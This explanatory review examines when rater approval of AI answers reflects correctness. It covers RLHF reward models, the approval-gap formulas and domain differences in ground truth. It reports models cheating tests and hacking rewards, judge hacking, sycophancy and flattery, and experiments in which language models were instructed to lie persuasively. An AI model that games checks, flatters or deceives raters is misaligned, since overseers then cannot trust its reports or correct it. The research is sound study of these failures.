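# Where human approval of answers tracks correctness and where it does not: a comparison of domains

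## Approval, correctness and why the difference matters for training

Developers train AI language models partly on human approval. People called raters read a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to write similar answers. This training works well as long as raters approve correct answers and reject wrong ones. How reliably they do this depends heavily on the question. For example, a rater who immediately spots bad travel advice may approve a bad proof.

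Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe a small case in which human approval did not track correctness. They tried a few informal debates on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One debate was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve in reasonable time without randomness, and BPP contains those it can solve in reasonable time if it may also make random choices and has a small chance of error. Most theorists expected the two classes to be equal. One debater argued honestly and the other lied, and the judge picked the liar as the honest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed, so a confusion that would have been easy to clear up lasted to the end.

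Suppose the liar had been a language model and the layperson's verdict had been its reward. Training would have reinforced everything that went into the winning argument, including the false claim. The model would then be slightly more likely to argue the same way on similar questions, and it would be rewarded again whenever a judge shared the misunderstanding. This can happen even if nobody wants a deceptive model. Irving and Askell write that a system that learns from human data might have "no notion of truth separate from what answers humans ...".

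Errors that human raters miss do reach the data that models learn from. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise other models' code, then ran these critics on ChatGPT training data that had been rated "flawless". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that the critics found hundreds of errors, even though most of the tasks did not involve code. Because this is a count and not a rate, it doesn't show how often raters miss errors.

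### How approval becomes a reward

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides it into three stages. Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good responses until it answers questions in roughly the right form. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and raters rank them or compare them in pairs.

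Raters are slow, and the last stage needs scores for far more answers than people could read. So developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what a rater would prefer. In the usual version it gives each answer a single number, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

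If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either one, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' actual choices.

In the third stage the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so that the quantity they maximise is

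$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{current model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how much drift costs. The penalty limits how far the model can go in search of a high score. It has no bearing on whether a high score goes with a correct answer. In production, developers go round this loop repeatedly, with fresh comparisons and updated reward models.

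Correctness enters the procedure only through the raters. The textbook's main example of success, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT models, was also judged by human preference. It was a real achievement that people preferred these models, which had gone through RLHF, to much larger models that had not.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake raters make. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes RLHF as estimating an underlying utility from noisy preference data. Occasional random mistakes slow the learning down, but with enough comparisons the better answers still come out ahead. More comparisons don't correct systematic mistakes. If most raters prefer a confident wrong diagnosis to a hedged right one, additional comparisons only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, warns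 of such systematic errors among people who check AI output. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists raters' prior beliefs, limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots as likely sources.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known way of doing this, adjusts the language model straight from the pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length guide, explains that the method pursues the same objective as training with a reward model. It avoids the errors a reward model can introduce, but the raters' own errors still affect the language model.

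### AI judges and automatic checks

Having people compare answers takes time and money, so developers often use another language model, an AI judge, instead. The procedure is otherwise the same and is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An AI judge can compare far more answers than a person can, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it may also pass its own biases on to the model being trained.

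An AI judge that isn't given the correct answer has to form an opinion from the answer in front of it, much as a human rater does. Training on such a judge's verdicts assumes that they track correctness, and Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that this assumption fails. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, which is a reason to expect this failure. A model that learns to convince the judge instead is reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in it rather than by doing the task better.

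The other variant uses a verifiable reward, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A program checks the answer against something fixed in advance, such as a known solution or a set of tests. It gives the reward only if the answer passes, and a smooth explanation does not increase it.

Even so, a check covers only what its designers thought to check. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, since cheating is the only way to pass. Still, models can hack verifiable rewards as well as approval, but engineers can inspect and repair a faulty test much more easily than they can correct a faulty intuition that most raters share. The bigger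 limit on verifiable rewards is that many questions have nothing to check an answer against.

### What settles the right answer

Judging an approved answer to be wrong requires a standard of correctness that does not depend on the rater. This standard is called ground truth, and its quality varies by domain.

Checking the correctness of code usually means running unit tests, which compare the program's outputs on chosen inputs with the expected ones. The result does not depend on anyone's skill at reading code. This matters because, as AISI points out, a judge may be unable to tell from reading alone whether a program will execute. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that no test includes.

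Mathematics has two strong forms of ground truth and a weaker one. Where a problem has a single final answer, a program can compare it with the key, although an answer reached by luck or by mistakes that cancel out will also pass. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every inference in a proof written in a formal language, which leaves very little to dispute except whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Ground truth is weaker for proofs in ordinary prose because an expert has to check them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduced a collection of long answers with marked errors, notes that accurate labels of this kind are slow and expensive to produce. Ground truth is therefore scarcest for long arguments, where raters probably need the most help.

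Researchers check medical answers against clinical guidelines, or ask doctors to score them against a list of criteria. A program can be tested by running it, but both of these methods rely on opinion, though from people who know far more than the patient. Guidelines also change over time and differ between countries. Some questions require expertise in more than one field. Irving and Askell give the example of whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They treat expert agreement as close enough to the truth for an informative experiment. That seems right for measuring how far laypeople fall short of doctors, but it would be a poor way to find errors that doctors share, and whole professions are sometimes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed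 to carry light waves, until experiment and then relativity forced them to drop it.

In history and politics, the ground truth is mostly documents. They can settle who signed what and when, but they help much less with questions of cause and blame, which are often what people argue about. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran into this problem when choosing questions for an experiment on judges' prior beliefs. People hold strong prior beliefs about politically polarised topics, but these topics often lack an objective answer to score against. The team instead wrote pairs of statements about scientific and technological developments, one true and one false.

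Even the answer key in such an experiment can be doubtful. One pair of statements in the study by Carro and colleagues concerns American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. In the statement marked true, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights. In the one marked false, it funded exploratory research and later gave up. But the ban applied only to flights over land, and Washington did pay for the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A rater who picked the "false" statement would count as mistaken despite having a fair case. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain experts verified their statements. One doubtful item among a hundred does little to undermine the study, but in any such experiment some apparent rater error will be error in the answer key.

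Whether approval is trustworthy depends on more than whether a task has clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, which have such criteria, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them, and point out that people judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though almost no one can write down the rule. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a body of research implies. Approval can also be unreliable on crisp tasks. Tests can settle whether a long program works, but a rater who only reads it may be unable to tell.

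### Where the question comes from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how a person could supervise them. People can demonstrate some tasks, so a machine can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, but can still judge the result, so these suit training on human preferences. In the hardest tasks, answers have flaws too subtle for a person to see, so human preferences are not a sound basis for training.

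Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human picks the winner. A novice cannot evaluate a move by a champion Go program, but if two copies of the program play the game out, the novice can read the final score. The scheme depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as a question for experiment. They noted that debate might fail if a judge already believes the false answer and no argument changes the judge's mind. One remedy they suggested is that, if people judge some questions better than others, it may be enough to know which questions they cannot judge with confidence. They would accept honest ignorance, but warned that "successful lies could be disastrous".

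A year later, Irving and Askell studied the human side of the problem, asking which questions people answer well and whether skill at judging in one domain carries over to another. They also saw that debate is hard to test. It is meant for questions with no other source of truth, since developers who had one would train on it directly, but without one nobody can tell whether the judge was right. Their solution was to experiment on questions where the researchers know the answer and the judge does not. Nearly all measurements since then have used this design, so any conclusion about questions without ground truth is an extrapolation from questions that have it.

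By 2026 researchers had become less concerned with raters' honest mistakes and more concerned with mistakes that could be exploited. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that every stage of alignment training relies on human judgement and that researchers have barely examined its psychology. In a companion workshop paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, they list distortions that psychologists have documented for decades. For example, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and an arbitrary starting number can pull their estimates towards it. They hold that the same distortions contaminate the feedback used to train commercial systems, but concede that few researchers have applied this literature to judgements of free-form text.

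A third paper from the same year, by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, is about what its title calls judge hacking, in which an AI system learns to exploit its judge's biases. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and the crucial test is the worst case among the claims a debater could reach, not the average case.

A measurement of how well raters judge ordinary answers may overstate how well they judge a model's answers once it has been trained on their approval. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 90 of a kind that raters always catch and 10 of a kind that they always miss, so the raters catch 90% of errors. If training on their approval removes the first kind, the model makes only 10 errors, which is a great improvement, but the raters catch none of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect this pattern in AI-generated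 research, with the surviving mistakes concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

The domain alone does not determine whether approval tracks correctness. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a forum post on experiments in code and logic, argues that what persuades a non-expert sometimes tracks quality on small tasks, but diverges from it as the work grows beyond what that person can inspect. In code, for example, a non-expert may be able to check a ten-line function but not a million-line program. For which kinds of question, then, is approval a good enough indicator of correctness to train on?

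## How the gap is measured

Comparing domains requires measures that mean the same thing for a medical answer as for a proof. The usual method comes from medical screening, where doctors judge a blood test by how often it misses people who have a disease and how often it flags people who don't. Researchers can likewise treat a rater as a test for correctness, and measure how often the rater rejects correct answers and how often they approve incorrect ones.

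### The rater as a noisy test

Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct. The rater approves a share f of the wrong answers, which is the false acceptance rate, and turns down a share m of the correct ones, which is the false rejection rate. Approved answers then come from two places. Correct answers make up c of the total, and the rater approves 1 − m of them. Wrong answers make up 1 − c, and the rater approves f of those. Together:

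$$\text{approval} = c(1-m) + (1-c)f$$

The approval gap is approval minus accuracy, so subtracting c gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-c)f - cm$$

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge approved, and the second is the correct answers that the judge rejected. Zhou derives this for AI judges, but the derivation also holds for human judges.

The formula also limits the gap to at most 1 − c, since f cannot exceed 1 and cm cannot be negative. Only wrong answers can push approval above accuracy, so the gap for a model that is right 90% of the time cannot exceed 10 percentage points. To reach the limit, a rater would have to approve every answer, right or wrong, which nearly happened in one of Zhou's training runs.

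Suppose a rater approves 40% of wrong answers (f = 0.4) and rejects 5% of correct ones (m = 0.05), and a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The rater approves 760 of the correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones. Approval is 0.84, the gap is 0.04, and 90% of the approved answers are correct. If the same rater judges answers to 1,000 harder questions, of which the model gets 300 right, the rater approves 285 correct answers and 280 wrong ones. The rater's error rates are the same, but the model now gives 700 wrong answers instead of 200, so the gap grows to 0.265 and about half of the approved answers are wrong.

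If the wrong answers also become more convincing, so that f rises to 0.9, the figures change as follows.

| Accuracy (c) | False acceptance (f) | Approval | Gap | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.565 | 0.265 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.615 | 31% |

In the last row the rater approves more than nine answers in ten, and over two thirds of the approved answers are wrong.

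The gap can also be negative. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that approval overstates accuracy when c is below f/(f + m) and understates it when c is above that point. For the rater with f = 0.4, that point is about 0.89. A model that is right 95% of the time would get only about 92% approval, even though this rater accepts two in five wrong answers. A small or negative gap may therefore mean only that the model rarely errs.

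### What the gap leaves out

The gap can be zero even when the rater judges answers no better than a coin toss would. If c, f and m are all 0.5, the rater approves half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so approval and accuracy are both 0.5 and the gap is zero. The same happens at other levels of accuracy. Someone who approves 80% of answers at random will show no gap on a model that is right 80% of the time.

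Discrimination is the approval rate of correct answers minus the approval rate of wrong ones, or 1 − m − f. Statisticians call it Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that it is also the slope of approval rate against accuracy, so the difference between two models' approval rates is the difference in their accuracy multiplied by discrimination. The models in the table are 50 points apart in accuracy. With f at 0.4, discrimination is 0.55 and their approval rates are 27.5 points apart. With f at 0.9, discrimination is 0.05 and their approval rates are 2.5 points apart. In the mathematical model of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the sign of discrimination determines whether training on the verdicts reduces or increases the share of wrong answers.

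The share of verdicts that are right is a poor substitute for discrimination because it depends on the mix of answers. Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were faulty. The first judge caught 76% of the faulty responses and cleared 85% of the rest, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had lower discrimination (0.49 against 0.61) but was right more often overall (90% against 85%), only because nearly all the responses were acceptable.

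Overall accuracy can also hide a change in people's judgement. In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's predictions left the accuracy of people's decisions roughly unchanged, but people followed the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong.

When f and m are known, the approval formula also works backwards:

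$$c = \frac{\text{approval} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges. The correction needs a rater who can tell correct answers from incorrect ones reasonably well. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For the rater with f = 0.9, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in measured approval moves the estimate of accuracy by 20 points.

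Lee and colleagues estimate an AI judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human ones, which they treat as the truth. This is reasonable for predicting what people would say, but it cannot reveal mistakes that people and the AI judge both make. Measuring a human rater's f requires a ground truth other than human verdicts.

A comparison of domains therefore needs to report f and discrimination as well as the gap. Reporting f alone is not enough, because a rater who rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. All three measures are averages, so they don't separate random mistakes from systematic ones. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found that whether mistakes are random or systematic matters more for training than how often they occur.

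### Choosing between two answers

Raters in RLHF usually compare answers instead of passing or failing each one. To test this kind of judgment, researchers show raters one correct and one wrong answer to the same question and count how often they prefer the wrong one, which would be 50% of the time if they guessed. *JudgeBench* (2024) applies this test to AI judges. Some pairs are harder for reasons that have little to do with content. In RM-Bench, a benchmark described in *AdaJudge* (2026), a pair is classed as hard when the correct answer has the plainer style.

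Pairwise results have a simple link to f and m if the rater judges the two answers separately and tosses a coin when both get the same verdict. The wrong answer wins outright when the rater accepts it and rejects the correct one, which happens in a share fm of pairs. It also wins half of the ties. The total comes to

$$P(\text{wrong answer preferred}) = \frac{f+m}{2}$$

For the rater in the example this is 22.5% of pairs, and it rises to 47.5% when f goes up to 0.9.

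In real comparisons, seeing two answers side by side changes what the judge notices. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took answers that AI judges had ranked lower and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored each answer on its own. The team had no ground truth for these answers, so the flips show how easily style sways a judge, not how often the judge is wrong. In a second test, they paired answers that followed the same instructions equally well. Judges scoring each answer alone gave both the same mark at least 85% of the time. Judges comparing the two could declare a tie, but did so in at most 7% of cases.

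The pairwise test also leaves out pairs in which both answers are wrong. A rater who must choose will still prefer one of them, and training will reward that answer. If a model is right 30% of the time, about half or more of its answer pairs contain no correct answer.

### Stated confidence

Some experiments ask people how likely an answer is to be correct, rather than whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. They summarised these estimates with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one.

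Suppose someone gives three correct answers ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers ratings of 85 and 50. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher rating in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

To turn ratings into verdicts, a researcher has to pick a cut-off, and each cut-off has its own f and m. In this example, a cut-off of 70 approves one of the two wrong answers and rejects one of the three correct ones. A cut-off of 88 rejects both wrong answers but also rejects two correct ones. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of correct answers approved against the share of wrong ones approved, for every possible cut-off. It therefore measures how well someone separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of how strict they are.

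The AUC doesn't measure overconfidence, because adding ten points to every rating doesn't change it. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also report calibration error. They group answers with similar ratings, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its answers that are correct, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. Like the approval gap, calibration error reflects a general tendency to believe too much, but it counts too little confidence as equally wrong.

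### Approving an answer and being persuaded by it

Persuasion research usually measures whether a belief changed, not whether people approve of an answer. Someone who is 95% sure of a false claim both before and after reading an answer that repeats it will approve the answer, although it did not persuade them. Someone whose confidence in the claim rises from 5% to 40% has been persuaded considerably but would still reject the answer. An argument for a widely held error can therefore get high approval with little persuasion, while an argument for an outlandish error can persuade people considerably and still get low approval.

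Recchia and colleagues measured belief change by asking people how likely a language model's guess was to be right, before and after they interacted with the model. The typical estimate rose from 0.53 to 0.81. On average, the odds participants gave rose about 4.5-fold for right guesses and about 2.2-fold for wrong ones. The difference between these increases is related to discrimination, but neither figure is a false acceptance rate. Calculating that rate would require each person's final belief and a cut-off for approval.

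The two measures, verdicts and changes of mind, can give different results even for the same people. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. In the terms used here, f was 0.56, m was 0.10 and discrimination was 0.34. However, they revised their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing a wrong AI rating and 17% of the time after seeing a correct one. Judged by these revisions alone, the experts would seem to have hardly noticed the errors, but the verdict is the measure that matters for training.

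### Why studies are hard to compare

A false acceptance rate of 0.4 in an experiment on medicine and 0.2 in another on code would not show that people judge code better. The experiments probably differed in several other ways, each of which can change the rate as much as the subject does.

The measured gap depends heavily on where the wrong answers come from. Researchers often plant errors so that they know what a rater should find. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which had a language model insert contradictions into scientific papers, acknowledges that unnatural wording may give them away. But McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble with bugs that contractors had inserted into code than with naturally occurring ones. However, a rater had already caught each of those natural bugs, so the sample excluded the ones that raters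 miss. The measured gap also depends on the size of the errors. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a researcher can roughly halve the detection rate by choosing smaller errors.

Some studies count the errors a reviewer catches but not its false alarms, and a comparison needs both. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where material had been removed and nothing false added. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have scored very well.

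The share of wrong answers shown can also change f and m, which the formulas treat as fixed properties of the rater, because people adjust to what they expect to see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven students did worse than a typical individual. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses became less common and false alarms more common. If people look for mistakes in answers as they look for cells, f will rise as models improve, because raters will meet fewer errors. Experimenters mostly show raters far more errors than an improved model would make. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) fixed the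 share of correct answers at 70%. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time.

A stronger model also makes different mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models judge each other's answers without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. So f, the share of wrong answers accepted, rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with the same judge and subject. The weak model tended to contradict itself, while the strong one made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

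This can make the gap and the false acceptance rate move in opposite directions. Suppose the weak model were right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%, with m at 0.05 for both. The gap would fall from 0.21 to 0.13, which would look like progress, but discrimination would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. Results from 2023 models may therefore be weak evidence of how well people judge late-2026 models.

Raters' working conditions also differ. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure raised participants' reliance on AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale of how far they moved towards the advice. The change is modest, and the measure does not separate good advice from bad. What raters can look up seems to matter more. *To Believe or Not To Believe* compared people who checked AI answers using a full document, automatically selected passages, or support written by a language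 model. Those given the model-written support were clearly the worst at judging wrong answers.

Studies disagree on whether paying people for accuracy improves their judgments. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), who were right 67.3% of the time without it and 68.9% with it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants rewarded for accuracy asked for AI advice less often and answered more accurately. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose tended, if anything, to defer more to wrong advice. Pay varies widely between studies, and nobody can yet correct for it when comparing them. Only about half of the 88 papers reviewed in *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) mention a bonus on top of basic pay.

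Finally, the answer key may be wrong, and not only in isolated cases. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn plain questions into database queries. A manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks found faults in 68 of them (34%), and 47 of those were still faulty after the benchmark's own later corrections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematical answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong. It found that 38.5% were correct, and that the checker had rejected most of these because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

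Errors like these make raters look worse than they are. If 38.5% of the answers the key marks as wrong are really correct, the earlier rater with f = 0.4 and m = 0.05 rightly approves 95% of those, but each approval is counted as a false acceptance. The measured false acceptance rate is then 0.61 instead of 0.4.

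## Why raters accept wrong answers, and what helps them catch errors

Raters would approve some wrong answers even if the experiment's answer key were perfect. A rater who doesn't know the answer relies on other features, such as how well the text reads, how long it is and how confident it sounds. A feature that makes all answers more convincing, right or wrong, raises the false acceptance rate f and lowers the false rejection rate m. Approval then rises further above accuracy, even though discrimination may not change.

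### Features that win approval without adding truth

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured the influence of fluent answers in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline any of them. Some could also consult a language model that nearly always got such details wrong. In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

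When accuracy earned no reward, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without the model and 9.2% with it. One of the experiments also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. The effect was just as strong when the model's answer appeared automatically rather than on request. However, these experiments varied whether people saw an answer, not how well it was written, so a clumsily written answer might have had a similar effect.

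Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared the effect of a bare answer with that of the same answer defended in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend, true or false, and had allowed it to lie. Debate researchers call this arrangement consultancy. In one experiment, some participants got a one-line hint stating the model's answer without reasons, instead of a conversation. On the last question, the model always defended a wrong answer when the participant had been very confident in the correct one. After the hint, 17% of participants changed their minds, compared with 42% after the conversation. A conversation adds reasons and replies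 to objections as well as fluent prose, so fluency can explain only part of the difference. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that a more conversational manner also raised people's trust in a chatbot, even when it was wrong.

Raters may not notice that they are judging an answer's form. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators scored several models' answers over three rounds. They often did not separate correctness from relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The team changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause of this shift.

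Longer answers also seem more trustworthy. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of a model's explanations and found that people had more confidence in the longer ones, although the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a Purdue University study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained misinformation. People still tended to trust the answers because they were polite and well expressed. The answers were also wordier than those of human programmers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of polish. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advocates wrote messages about four times as long as those of human advocates and persuaded more people, but exchanging more messages did not make an advocate more successful.

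In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write more and less assertive answers, and annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. But tone can also help people judge answers. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded explanations to sound unsure where the model's confidence was low, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Politeness may help too. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found that people taking a difficult quiz were less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers when the chatbot was polite.

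Models can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which is known as sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct answer.

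Flattery is a cruder way of siding with the reader. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in their 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the best predictor that an AI advocate would win. After controlling for other tactics, flattery was associated with 1.83 times the odds of success, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. The advocate might have flattered people more when they were already coming round, although flattery in its first message also predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49. Only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show whether it caused the success. Persuasion doesn't require flattery, though. GPT-5, the model in their last experiment, was still very persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the earlier GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

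There is less evidence that technical vocabulary wins approval. In these conversations, neither mathematics nor appeals to scientific principles reliably predicted success, and appeals to authority were associated with failure. The models also used mathematics more often when defending true answers, so participants had some reason to be impressed by it. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults check claims about climate change with ChatGPT, and found that they gave more credence to answers that were semantically richer and more positive in tone. This was a correlation in conversations that the participants steered themselves, so it doesn't show that adding technical terms to an answer would make it more credible.

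### What people learn from feedback

Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn which adviser to trust. Over the first four conversations, the model defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. The first three experiments paired psychology students with GPT-4.5, and the fourth paired adults recruited online with GPT-5.

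The percentages under the model's record are the share of participants who switched to its answer on the last question.

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer | Feedback | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
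| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Without feedback, people followed the model no less often after four wrong answers in a row. In Experiment 3 they followed it slightly more often when it had the bad record, although that difference could easily be chance. With feedback, people did take the record into account, but 61% of those in Experiment 1 still followed a model they had just seen fail four times. They knew little about the last question, and about 40% would have switched by guessing.

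Experiment 3 gives the most direct evidence on false acceptance, because the model's last answer was always wrong. When the model had a bad record, people accepted that answer 21% of the time with feedback and 48% without. When it had a good record, they accepted it 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without. Averaged over the two records, the rates were 44% with feedback and 43% without, so people learned about the model's record from feedback but did not get better at judging the last answer.

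This complicates training, because a useful model is right most of the time. Raters who regularly see the correct answers will come to trust such a model and may accept more of the errors it still makes. Epping and colleagues similarly found that people looking for cancerous cells missed more of them when they were rare.

People without feedback did notice some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they sided with the model in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had heard only false claims, and had resisted many of them, trusted the model no less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still followed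 it. They thought its mistakes were about equally likely to be honest errors or deliberate deception, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

In Experiment 4, participants were advised by either GPT-5 or another participant and were not told which. In the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements and the human advisers won 50%. Trust in an AI adviser seems to start high and fall only when people see it fail. How often they see it fail depends on the subject. A programmer who runs a faulty function may learn of the fault in seconds. The effects of bad career advice take months to appear, and by then other causes could explain them. Many historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

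### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Unlike feedback, explanations and sources reach people before they judge an answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants relied on its explanations, looked for sources and became suspicious when it contradicted itself. The team then had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, came with an explanation and included clickable links to sources, and every participant saw all these variations.

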